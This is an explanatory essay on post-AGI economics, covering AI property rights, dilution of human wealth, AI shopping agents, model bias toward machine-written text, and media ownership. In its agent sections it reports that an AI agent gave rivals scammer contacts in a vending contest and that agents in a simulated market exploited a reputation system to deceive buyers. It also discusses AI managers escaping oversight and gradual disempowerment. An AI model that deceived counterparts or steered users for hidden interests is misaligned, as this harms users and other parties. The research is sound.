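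A mistaken grant of property rights to AI systems looks harder to undo than a mistaken ban. A legislature that lifted a ban too late would lose some years of useful trade. If it tried to revoke those rights, it would face rich owners with good lawyers, and perhaps constitutional protections for property. This favours waiting, at least while nobody can tell how an AI system would use its wealth.

### Why existing owners might lose their share

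Suppose AI systems gain the right to keep what they earn, while people own everything at the start. In an argument cited in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge says people would still lose their dominant position, even if the transition were entirely peaceful. He gives four reasons why their share of wealth would fall, and adds a fifth reason, that owners have weak control over managers.

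An economic revolution creates new kinds of capital. Before industrialisation, most wealth was farmland, which produced a fairly predictable income. Factories and railways were riskier but could grow much faster, so someone who began with one mill could eventually become richer than a family with a large estate. After AGI, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something that does not exist yet, and the people who own most of today's capital might own little of them.

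Millidge's second reason is that investors cannot really solve this by owning a small piece of everything through an index fund. Index funds hold companies that are already on the stock market, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new companies, some of which need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Suppose listed companies grow from $100 trillion to $140 trillion, and private start-ups grow from nothing to $60 trillion. An investor who owned the entire stock market would have made 40%, but their share of all company wealth would have fallen from 100% to 70%.

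Patel mentions the same difficulty when he discusses why the Rockefellers' descendants do not control everything. A very small part of the economy of a century ago produced most of the value created since. Before index funds, a family could easily fail to invest in that part, and its wealth would then stagnate.

Millidge's third reason is value leakage, the part of new wealth that existing owners fail to capture. Suppose one lender controls all the capital and can lend $100 to each of three firms, run by AI systems that could use the loans to make profits of $12, $15 and $25. If the lender knew these figures, it could charge each firm its whole profit and collect $52. If it doesn't know them, it has to charge every firm the same price. At $12 all three firms borrow and it collects $36. At $15 two borrow and it collects $30, and at $25 only one borrows and it collects $25. The best single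 price is therefore $12, which leaves the firms with $16, or 31% of the profit.

Competition between lenders would leave them even more. Millidge thinks medieval landlords avoided this problem because everybody knew roughly what a field could produce, so landlords could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus.

The example works because the lender charges a fixed price. Someone who owns all the shares in a firm does not have to predict its profits, because she receives them whatever they are. Human founders can usually demand some of the shares, since they could take their skills elsewhere. An AI system that belongs to its developer can't do that unless it can escape or the law lets it leave. So value leakage could enrich AI systems that are already independent, but it doesn't explain how they would become independent.

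The fourth reason is dilution. If the original owners capture less than 100% of new wealth, newcomers will own part of the economy in the next round and receive part of its growth. If people lose 1% of their share in each round, they have 0.99ⁿ of the total after n rounds, which falls to half in about 69 rounds.

If 1% passes from people to AI systems each round, people's share of total wealth could take decades or millennia to halve, depending on how long a round lasts and whether the 1% is taken from people's gains or from everything they own. If a round is the time in which total wealth doubles, and the 1% is taken from gains, people's share takes 138 doublings to halve. That is about 3,200 years if the economy grows 3% a year, and about 365 years if it grows 30% a year.

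Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value in today's economy. If half of people's gains went to AI systems, the human share would halve in 2.4 doublings, which would take about 57 years at 3% growth and just over six years at 30%. But the value that existing owners miss out on today goes to other people, such as founders and employees with shares, so the amount is weak evidence of how much AI systems would receive, which might be nothing.

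### The landed aristocracy

Like Duvenaud, Millidge compares people after AGI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital when new industries needed large investments, which should have put them in an excellent position. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most or all of their importance.

British economic history supports the general direction, but landowners' decline was slow. By Piketty's estimates, farmland was more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and a small fraction by 1910. But the historian W. D. Rubinstein studied what rich people left when they died and found that landowners were still more than half of the very wealthiest until about 1880, more than a century after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771.

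Some landowners also gained from the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his estate to Manchester. The Grosvenor family became very rich from land in London, which rose in value as the city grew. Much of the damage to other estates came later, when cheap grain from North America pushed down farm incomes from the 1870s and governments then raised inheritance taxes. Barnett argues, in defence of peaceful disempowerment, that many aristocrats kept or improved their standard of living while their class lost influence.

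The British landowners are a good example of relative decline, and a warning that it can continue for generations after its causes appear. But they are a poor guide to how fast it would happen after AGI. If dilution depends on how many times the economy doubles, an economy growing at 30% a year would produce as much dilution in a decade as nineteenth-century Britain did in more than a century.

The comparison also assumes that AI systems would have property rights, which we can't confirm from history. The newcomers who overtook the landowners were people, and the law let them keep their profits and wages. Steam engines did much of the work in their factories, but the engines' share of the proceeds went to their owners. Without property rights, an AI system would be more like an engine than a factory owner, however intelligent it was.

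### How quickly a small fortune could catch up

Dilution describes wealth passing from people to AI systems. AI systems could also overtake people without receiving anything more from them, if their wealth grew faster. Let R be the ratio of AI-held wealth to human wealth at the start, and g the difference between their yearly growth rates. With continuous growth, the ratio after t years is

R × e^(gt)

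and the two fortunes are equal when t = ln(1/R)/g. If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, R is 1/99 and ln(99) is about 4.6. With growth 3 percentage points faster, they reach half of all wealth in about 153 years. At 10 points, it takes about 46.

| AI systems' starting share | 1 point faster | 3 points faster | 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | 153 years | 46 years |
| 0.01% | 921 years | 307 years | 92 years |
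| 0.0001% | 1,382 years | 461 years | 138 years |

An AI fortune that begins 10,000 times smaller takes only three times as long to catch up with human wealth. Keeping AI-held wealth small would therefore delay this but not prevent it if AI wealth kept growing faster.

AI-held wealth could outgrow human wealth even if AI systems and people earned the same returns, because people spend some of theirs. Without wages, wealth grows at the rate of return times the share of returns that is saved. If everyone earns 10% a year, and people spend 30% of that while AI systems spend nothing, AI-held wealth grows 3 percentage points faster. If people spend all of their returns, the gap is 10 points. This assumes that AI systems have money to save and no expenses of their own.

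### Would AI systems have anything to save?

Davidson doubts that AI wealth would outgrow human wealth. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that AI pay could fall to a subsistence wage, just enough to cover the computing cost of running the system. Suppose an AI accountant earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. The $8 difference is a reason to launch more copies, until there are so many that pay falls to about $2. The number of human workers can't grow this quickly, because raising and training one takes about twenty years. At $2 an hour, the AI accountant spends all its pay on staying in operation and has nothing left to invest.

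The running cost can also rise. Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had come out and the total supply of computing power had grown. His explanation is that smarter models make each hour on a chip more valuable. If so, the chip's owner, usually a company that belongs to people, can collect much of the gain from better AI as rent, even while the AI system only covers its costs.

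A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that monkeys would be no safer from human domination if people multiplied until they were all living at subsistence level. Davidson answers that AI systems without disposable income would have little influence over what the economy produces, and that much of the economy would still serve people, whereas hardly any of the human economy serves monkeys. This is a reasonable answer about spending, but a very large population of AI systems could still harm people by using up land and energy just to keep running.

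Another objection is that the same reasoning implies that companies never grow, because competition makes their costs equal to their revenue. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size or from networks of users. Davidson concedes that AI pay probably won't fall all the way to running costs, but expects it to come close. Barnett is less sure, because the first AI workers might be scarce enough to earn more, and regulation could keep them scarce by making new ones expensive to create.

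The subsistence argument is convincing for work that any copy can do. It does not apply to profits from a patent or a popular platform, or to gifts like the ones Truth Terminal received. Barnett suggests that an AI system could also keep managing a billionaire's money after he dies, still following his old wishes. If an AI system were allowed to keep just one such windfall, it would earn a return on that capital like any other investor, and low wages would no longer hold it back.

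People could also tax AI income, though one commenter expects this to be about as hard as taxing companies. Low wages and taxes would both slow how fast AI systems accumulate wealth, but would keep that accumulation at zero only if they also covered profits and gifts.

### Could human investors keep up?

Davidson's answer to the indexing problem is that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for others today. A human investor would then have advice as good as any AI investor's. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that good advice was not enough, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

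Another commenter replied that such rules would exclude most AI systems too. The first commenter answered that a few AI systems would be inside the successful companies and could copy themselves quickly to exploit their position. But people with the same access could run AI systems that did the same. Davidson concluded that the rules would mainly favour people allowed to invest over everyone else, including AI systems. Nobody in the exchange gave a reason why AI investors as a group would earn higher returns than the best-placed human investors.

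Even if they invested better, human owners could still lose their property. The replies argue that property rights become more important once people live on returns from capital. Davidson asks why, since wages already depend on a working state. The reply is that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to eat. Owners could also lose their shares legally, for example if a company forced them to sell at a low price through a transaction too complicated for them to contest. AI advisers would help with this only if they acted in the owners' interests.

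Davidson sketches a scenario in which they aren't. To compete, people have to use AI systems that give them less than 1% of the value the systems create and divert the rest to other goals. The public gradually accepts this as normal, and anyone who refuses to take part falls behind. No AI system needs legal title to anything. Davidson considers the scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because the flaws would have to persist for years while millions of AI systems could be working to fix them. The flaws could last much longer if they made the systems bad at that work or unwilling to do it.

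### Owners who want wealth for its own sake

The growth of wealth depends as much on how much its owners save as on the returns they earn. Trammell's argument is about people who always want more capital, and Patel extends it to AI systems and the companies that use them. A kind of natural selection would favour those that reinvest, even if nobody designed an AI system to be greedy. Imas says he sees no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI system to prefer dealing with humans, so it might have little use for the human services that people spend money on.

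Imas expects that accumulation would slow somewhat if people had enough of what machines produce, because the return on further investment would fall and rich owners would have less reason to save. People who value accumulation for its own sake would still save, but Trammell notes that heirs and foundations have spent such people's fortunes in the past. An AI owner would have no heirs and need not die of old age, so it could avoid having its fortune spent this way. It could still lose the money on a bad bet or be shut down.

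Human owners who save all their returns could protect the human share. Suppose that AI systems and a few human families each hold 1% of wealth and save all their returns, while everybody else holds 98%, which grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly. The families and the AI systems always hold equal shares, so AI systems never hold more than half of all wealth. After about 153 years, each of the three groups has roughly a third. Everybody else's share then keeps falling towards zero, and nearly all human wealth ends up with the few families.

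This is close to Davidson's view that the more likely danger is extreme concentration of wealth among people. It also means that humans keeping a large share of wealth would be little comfort to most people.

These calculations all start with AI systems that already have some wealth, but the deciding factor is whether they can keep any of what their work produces. If human owners receive all of it, AI-held wealth starts at zero and stays there, whatever the growth rate. If AI systems can keep even a small part, low wages only slow their accumulation of wealth, and the outcome depends on whether they save more than the most patient human owners over a very long time. Bans like Tennessee's deal with legal title, so a company would not break them if its human shareholders could no longer follow or change what its AI systems did with the profits.

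## What would AI systems buy, for themselves and on people's behalf?

AI systems could change what an economy produces by spending their own money or by choosing how to spend people's money. No AI system owns enough yet for its own spending to matter. But people already let software pick products for them, and researchers have begun to test how well it chooses.

### An AI system's own spending

In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025) describes an economy whose main customers are machines. Technology companies would sell AI systems energy, memory, network access and processing power. The AI systems would earn cryptocurrency by working for other companies and spend it on whatever helped them work better. Rushkoff attributes this vision to AI billionaires who will need customers once people have lost their jobs, though he doesn't quote any of them.

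Economists would normally count these purchases as costs of production rather than consumption. When a taxi driver buys petrol, the fare covers the cost, and statisticians count only the fare because adding the petrol would count it twice. Similarly, the AI accountant spends all of its $2 an hour on computing, which is part of the cost of producing the accounts its client pays for. If competition pushes AI pay down to running costs, as Davidson expects, a trillion AI customers could spend a great deal without much influence on what the economy is for.

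In his February 2026 essay on post-AGI economics, Kulveit points out that standard models trace all value back to what people want. Firms seek profit, but the models treat profit as a means, because it ends up with human owners and workers who spend it on themselves. An AI system that owned capital and spent leftover money on its own goals would not fit these models. If economists counted its purchases as consumption, as Kulveit suggests, total consumption could rise while people consumed less. For example, if people and AI systems each consumed $50 trillion worth of goods in one year, and people consumed $45 trillion and AI systems $75 trillion the next, total consumption would rise by 20% while people's consumption fell by 10%.

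### Telling consumption from investment

It could be hard to tell what an AI system's purchases were for. Imagine a firm run by AI systems that has $1 billion in assets, earns 10% a year and spends nearly all of those earnings on more computing power. Its purchase records would look the same whether the spending was an investment to pay shareholders more later, a running cost of meeting growing customer demand, or consumption by AI systems that simply value having more computing power. In the last case, the firm would have no reason ever to stop buying.

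We could learn more from the firm's payouts, but only slowly. If it reinvests 90% of its earnings, its assets grow by 9% a year, and after 50 years it has $74 billion and has paid out about $8 billion. If it reinvests everything, it has $117 billion and has paid out nothing. A patient shareholder might reasonably prefer the larger firm, as long as she could still make it pay her. If she couldn't, she would have owned the money only on paper while the AI systems had the use of all of it.

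People also reinvest profits they could spend. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take Meta's profits as dividends and spend them, but would rather have the company build data centres. Constant reinvestment is therefore weak evidence that a machine has goals of its own, and shareholders who see it would have little reason to suspect a machine that does.

National accounts could miss this kind of spending altogether. Trammell and Patel discuss a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to other star systems and builds copies of itself. Trammell notes that gross domestic product counts only final consumption and investment. If the law treated the probe as a person who owned itself, building a copy might count as neither, just as having a child doesn't count as investment today. He thinks the labour share, as statisticians usually measure it, could even be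 high in such a world, presumably because the figures would include what people still bought from each other but not what the probes did.

The same confusion would make AI systems harder to tax. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI systems could form legal organisations in which consumption, trade, employment and capital spending are hard to tell apart. Davidson finds this interesting because it could shift the economy towards AI preferences while avoiding tax, even if nobody paid AI systems a wage. The consumption tax that Trammell and Patel discuss would collect nothing from purchases that a firm could describe as investment. A tax on capital would work better, since the tax office wouldn't need to know why the firm bought its computers.

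### Who would buy the output?

Companies may not need Rushkoff's machine customers, because they may not run out of buyers even if nobody earns wages. Citrini, an investment research firm, predicted otherwise in a widely shared scenario, in which AI replaces office workers and their lost salaries reduce everyone else's sales, causing a recession.

Imas worked out what it would take for the economy to shrink in this way. The owners would receive the money that used to pay wages, so total spending would fall only if they wanted to buy nothing more and also refused to invest what was left. Patel finds it especially hard to believe that they wouldn't invest, since they would have just acquired machines able to do almost any job. Imas agrees that these conditions are improbable, and says he set them out to show how much the scenario requires.

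The argument implies that an economy without wages wouldn't need AI consumers, because human owners could keep the machines in use by investing. Workers could still be destitute while the economy grew quickly, and Imas accepts that fast automation could leave many people unemployed for some time.

The mix of goods the economy produced would change a great deal. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and spend it on household goods, while owners receive $40, spend $20 on household goods and invest $20. If owners then receive all $100, spend $30 on household goods and invest $70, household goods fall from $80 of every $100 to $30, and factories, chips and power stations make up the rest. If the economy also grew tenfold, it would still produce more household goods than before, but they would be goods that owners wanted.

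People can make far more machines without spending a larger share of their income on them. Patel says that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, a result he credits to the economist Chad Jones. Prices fell so quickly that spending on computing grew more slowly than spending on everything else. Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Computing would come to make up most of the economy only if someone kept finding uses worth paying for. An AI system might do that if no amount of computing could satisfy its goals, but so might a person with similar goals.

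### Do current models have preferences?

An AI system has to want something, or at least act as if it does, to be a consumer in Kulveit's sense. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested part of this by asking language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely than smaller models' choices did. A stable ranking would help predict what a model would buy if it had money. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model might act differently when a choice had consequences.

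Choices between particular items can be much less stable. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, and showed each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the results and found that order often mattered more than content. In the median run with the necessary records, the model chose the same position in both orders for 40% of the items. The figure ranged from 8% to 84% across runs. GPT-3.5 chose the film summary listed first 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a later run on the same day.

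A model that picks whichever item it reads first hardly has a preference between the items. All five models were released in 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose more consistently.

Models also favour some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports such hidden preferences, which differ between models, in experiments with news stories, research papers and products. The study doesn't establish whether models acquire these preferences from their initial training text or from later training. A developer could therefore sell an assistant that favours certain newspapers or shops without intending it to.

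A model that favours one newspaper when finding news for a user may only have a habit in how it does its job. To be a consumer, it would need a goal that it kept pursuing when nobody had given it a task, and it would have to be willing to give up other things to achieve that goal.

### What happens when AI systems deal with each other

Groups of AI agents can develop shared habits that no one gave them. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a game in which pairs picked names from a list and scored if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet groups settled on a single name. Groups could strongly favour certain names even when the agents showed no bias individually, and a committed minority could make the rest switch.

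Agreeing on a name is a very small piece of culture, but the result suggests that testing shopping agents one at a time could miss biases that appear only when many of them interact. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people with money will avoid AI systems whose shared culture harms them, if they can recognize the harm. But habits that arise when AI systems interact could be particularly hard for customers to see.

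Agents can also take advantage of each other. The company Andon Labs runs a contest in which AI agents manage vending machines and often ask their rivals for help. In earlier rounds agents tended to help, but when rivals asked Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, it gave them contact details for scammers.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found similar behaviour in a simulated online market, where sellers knew the quality of their goods and buyers had to rely on advertising and reputation. The agents exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to. Deception fell when the market enforced warrants. Good rules might therefore partly make up for badly behaved agents, at least while people write and enforce the rules.

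### Spending money that belongs to someone else

People could keep all their wealth and still have little say in how it is spent. One reason Millidge expects human owners to lose their position is that they already have little control over the companies they own. Managers work on one business all day, know how it runs and have the legal power to make decisions, while a shareholder with small stakes in 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge argues that ownership mostly protects investors from managers' worst abuses. AI managers would be even harder to supervise because they would work faster, take in more information and coordinate better with each other. He thinks people might lose practical control long before AI systems owned more than people did.

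Today's shareholders accept this arrangement and still receive profits. They rely on auditors, boards of directors and the threat that a badly run company will be taken over. These protections work only if somebody outside the company understands what it is doing. AI auditors might understand what AI managers are doing, but the shareholders would then have to trust the auditors.

Kulveit suggests that AI systems could collect income in people's names while people had very little say in how it was used. The example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. At first the king had a lot of say in the duties and could use the revenue. The office still works in the king's name, but he no longer controls the taxes or the money.

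But the king lost his power over taxes to Parliament and ministers, not to the tax collectors. An AI system that decided for itself how to use its owners' income would be more like a tax office that had started writing the budget.

Davidson replies that an aligned agent would carry out its owner's wishes, and that only fairly serious misalignment would prevent this. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An owner arguably gains control by delegating if the agent gets her more of what she wants than she could have got by herself.

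What an AI agent buys for people depends largely on whom it is aligned with. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. Davidson replies that gradual disempowerment would then worry him much less than AI that seeks power. But a shopping assistant could meet Kulveit's standard and still steer customers towards shops that pay its developer a commission. The customers would own the money and the developer would fully control the assistant, yet the money would go to shops the customers wouldn't have chosen.

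### How well AI agents shop

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes buying through an AI assistant as a principal–agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of hiring someone whose interests or knowledge differ from your own. For small purchases, researchers can test an assistant by changing one detail of a product and seeing whether the assistant's choice changes.

According to *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), what an AI shopping agent buys depends on where the product appears in the listing. Position also affects human shoppers, who look more often at the centre of a display and the middle shelves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online shop with eight categories of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each category had eight products, arranged in two rows of four. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two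 of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, already powered commercial shopping agents.

AI agents may differ from human shoppers in degree rather than in kind. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, varying ratings, prices and nudges. Each affected the agents more than it affects people. Agents treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings are often a poor guide to more objective measures of quality, and they paid less attention to price when ratings were available. Selling to such agents would be very profitable for anyone able to buy fake reviews.

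Flattering descriptions also sway agents' choices. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools, such as weather services, after reading descriptions written by the providers. When a description was filled with praise like "world-class", both models tested picked that tool more often, by about 43 percentage points. Claims that the agent could have checked had no more effect than praise. Some agents picked a praised tool that could not do the job, even though its description stated the limitation. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions changed the choices of only one model in five.

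These mistakes shift control from buyers to sellers. Whoever writes the listing, usually a person or a company, gets money that a more careful buyer would have spent elsewhere. That is a serious problem for customers, but the agents show no sign of buying things for themselves, so it is different from AI systems directing wealth towards their own goals.

Agents sometimes do better than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a 2011 experiment with people about services like car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Simulated customers earned less than human ones in some versions and several times as much in others. The results evidently depended a great deal on how the researchers set up the market and the agents, so it would be premature to say that agents are good or bad buyers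 in general.

A customer's results may also depend on which agent she can afford. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier research on agents bargaining with each other, in which some models did much better than others and agents sometimes overspent. It also points out that people may describe what they want in words without setting a numerical limit. A request for "something nice for my mother" leaves the agent much more to decide than a budget of $40 does.

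### A taste for machine-written text

Laurito and colleagues found a bias in the five models they tested that could affect who earns money as well as what people buy. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, using real product listings, the papers' own abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries. Each model wrote its own description of every item, then had to recommend one item from each pair of descriptions. Since both descriptions were of the same thing, a model judging only the item should have had no preference.

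Machine-written descriptions might be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each one. The percentages below show how often people and models picked the item with the machine-written description.

| Item | Writer | Human judges | Models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
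| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap for products is large enough to change which seller leads a market. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, and one of them has GPT-4 write its listing. If buyers behave like the human judges, that shop gets 36% of sales, and if they all delegate to models like these, it gets 89%. It would overtake its rival once about a quarter of purchases were delegated. This assumes the other shop doesn't react, though it could have a model write its listing too. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax", which people would have to pay to be treated equally. They also raise the more speculative possibility that independent AI agents would come to prefer dealing with each other and gradually push people out of the economy.

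The human side of the comparison consisted of only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and they weren't real customers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a letter about the study, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that larger and more varied human samples are needed. They defend the comparison by noting that shops often hire professionals to write listings and that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They also argue that models reacting only to style would still be making an error, because a fluent description is poor evidence that the product is better.

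Żatuchin's re-analysis asks whether each model favours its own writing or whether they all like the same kind of text. He describes the share of choices that go to the machine-written version as

share = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + own-model premium

where the premium applies only when a model judges its own text. Across 21,828 valid choices it was 1.9 percentage points. To see whether this could be chance, he shuffled which chooser counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The data would probably have revealed a premium of 3.4 points or more, so any real one is small. On products, by contrast, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

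A shared taste could affect a market more than five separate ones, because the biases of different shoppers' assistants would add up instead of partly cancelling out. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he says the result bears on its business. Anyone can check his figures against the public data. He used the original choices, so his work does not replicate the result with newer models, but he cites research on AI search engines which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about 80% of their preferences about web pages.

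The film results are the most relevant to culture, and they are much weaker than those for products. The models chose films with GPT-4's summaries 12 percentage points more often than people did, but they did not favor GPT-3.5's summaries any more than people did. People also chose the machine-written summaries well over half the time. All the films dated from before 2013, so the experiment tested how models respond to machine-written descriptions of films made by people. An assistant that picked films this way would change which human work got an audience, but it might have no preference for films made by machines.

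## Do the people who pay for culture decide what it says?

Studios had made all the films in that experiment to sell tickets to people. Davidson's reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on money continuing to shape culture this way once AI systems do the writing and filming. He grants that AI systems will probably make most of the culture people consume.

### Davidson's argument from demand

The argument takes up only a few sentences of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it is:

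1. People keep most of the money.
2. Money directs the demand for culture.
3. Producers, including AI systems, make what that demand pays for.
4. So people keep their influence over culture.

Premise 1 requires only that humans together have much more money than AI systems. If a few thousand families owned everything, the "people" in line 4 would be those families.

Premise 2 assumes that audiences pay for what they watch and read, and choose it themselves. This is less true of someone who reads a free newspaper or whose AI assistant picks the film. Premise 3 assumes that producers would rather earn money than spread their own opinions, and that audiences notice when the content changes and have alternatives. The argument also takes people's wants as given, an assumption Kulveit disputes. Davidson himself says the argument is not conclusive.

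A commenter on his notes says that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for. The courtiers would plausibly have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but there weren't any. The commenter expects AI to end this kind of shortage, since it could supply wit with any politics a reader liked. If so, readers who could pay would have more influence over content than they had in the eighteenth century.

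### Newspapers and their readers

Media economists have tested premise 3 by asking whether a newspaper's politics follow those of its readers or its owner. To measure a newspaper's politics without relying on anyone's impression, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro looked for phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked 1,000 such phrases and counted them in the news text of more than 400 American dailies.

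NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), a summary of a working paper, reports that readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant, more than any other factor. Neither the owner's ideology nor the owner's political donations were significantly related to slant. Chains let each newspaper suit its own market. Most newspapers were already close to their most profitable slant, and even a small move away from it would have lost them about 3% of their circulation.

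Readers might instead have picked up their politics from the paper, which would also produce a match. In the version they published in 2010, Gentzkow and Shapiro checked for this by predicting each area's politics from church attendance, which a newspaper probably does little to change. Readers still appeared to drive slant. A more serious limit is that most of these owners were probably in business to make money. A few owners who bought a paper to change people's minds could easily go unnoticed in an average over 400 papers.

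### What happened when Sinclair bought local stations

Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American television company, requires its stations to air commentary that it produces centrally, much of it conservative. In September 2017 it bought 14 stations from a smaller company, Bonten, ten of which produced their own news. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, collected news transcripts from 743 stations across the country and compared the Bonten stations with rivals in the same markets before and after the sale. A hurricane or a scandal in Washington would affect both groups, so the difference between their changes is an estimate of the new owner's effect on coverage.

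The table is based on their regressions comparing stations within the same market.

| Measure | Change at rivals | Change at bought stations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National politics, share of coverage | −1.4 points | +1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Local politics, share of coverage | −0.7 points | −2.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Slant (higher is more conservative) | −0.021 | +0.002 | +0.023 |
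| Households watching a newscast | +990 | +380 | −610 |

The increase in national politics coverage is about a quarter of what the average station airs. The difference in slant is roughly one standard deviation across all stations, but almost all of it comes from the rivals moving left that autumn while the bought stations stayed where they were. It is still an effect of ownership if the bought stations would otherwise have moved left too, which is plausible because the two groups had followed similar trends before the sale.

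The fall in viewing was too small to distinguish from zero, though a loss of about 2,000 households would also fit the data. The average may hide both losses and gains in viewers. The Journalist's Resource, summarizing the research, reports that the acquired stations lost a significant number of viewers in Democratic-leaning areas and gained slightly in Republican-leaning ones.

Sinclair had a commercial reason to make these changes even if nobody had asked for them. A segment about Washington can run on every station it owns, but a report on a school board is useful in only one market. Martin and McCrain found that the stations Sinclair bought increased their coverage of scandals around President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which a purely partisan owner is unlikely to have wanted. They also point out that news programmes bundle politics with weather, crime and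 sport. Someone who watches mainly for the forecast may put up with a lot of politics she dislikes.

They suspected that viewers would leave eventually. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households watching each newscast than rivals in the same market, a gap of nearly 30%. But *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) found that Sinclair tends to buy stations whose news already has low ratings, which could account for much of that gap. Using data on many more purchases between 2011 and 2019, the paper ruled out an average fall in viewing of more than about 2.7% after Sinclair took over.

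The same paper shows that large owners do not all behave alike. Mentions of local places fell by about 10% when Sinclair bought a station and rose by a similar amount when Nexstar did. Gray, the third owner studied, made no clear difference. Mentions of local politicians changed more, by 30% to 40% of the usual level, again in opposite directions for Sinclair and Nexstar. Viewers hardly reacted, and Martin and colleagues conclude that audiences place only weak limits on what owners can do. The paper mainly measured how local the news was, so it does not confirm the earlier result on slant, which still depends on a small number of stations over a few months.

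The newspaper and television results are compatible if owners' influence over content depends on how much business they would lose by departing from what their audience wants. Newspaper owners stayed close to their readers' politics, and Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that departing from them would be expensive. Television owners found changes that saved or earned money and drove few viewers away.

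### When the audience does not pay

Most viewers get local television news in exchange for watching advertisements. The average half-hour newscast that Martin and colleagues studied carried 8.5 minutes of them, worth about $8,200. In their preferred estimates, Sinclair lengthened the advertising by 6.3% and Nexstar by 3.9%. Viewers therefore had to watch more advertising for the same programme, and few of them switched off.

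Advertisers pay to reach viewers who might buy something, so a viewer who loves a programme earns the station no more than one who is too tired to change the channel. Suppose that, after full automation, advertisers pay 50 cents to reach someone who owns shares and 2 cents to reach someone living on a small public payment. A programme watched by 100,000 shareholders would bring in $50,000, while one watched by a million poorer people would bring in $20,000. Stations would make more programmes for the smaller audience, even though everyone watched for free.

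Advertising also weakens one of Davidson's answers to Kulveit. When Kulveit argued that AI systems producing most of culture would shape what people want, Davidson replied that humans would own or control those systems. A commenter then asked why people already farm clickbait. The owners might be shareholders in a company whose bots compete to produce the most clickable posts, and none of them would need to like or read the posts. In that case, human ownership would only ensure that people received the profits.

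Some owners aren't seeking profits. The American billionaire Sheldon Adelson launched the Israeli newspaper *Israel Hayom* in 2007, with encouragement from Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition. It was free, and within four years it was the most widely read newspaper in the country. *Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, a paper by Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts in *The Journal of Politics*, reports that the newspaper lost about $27 million a year.

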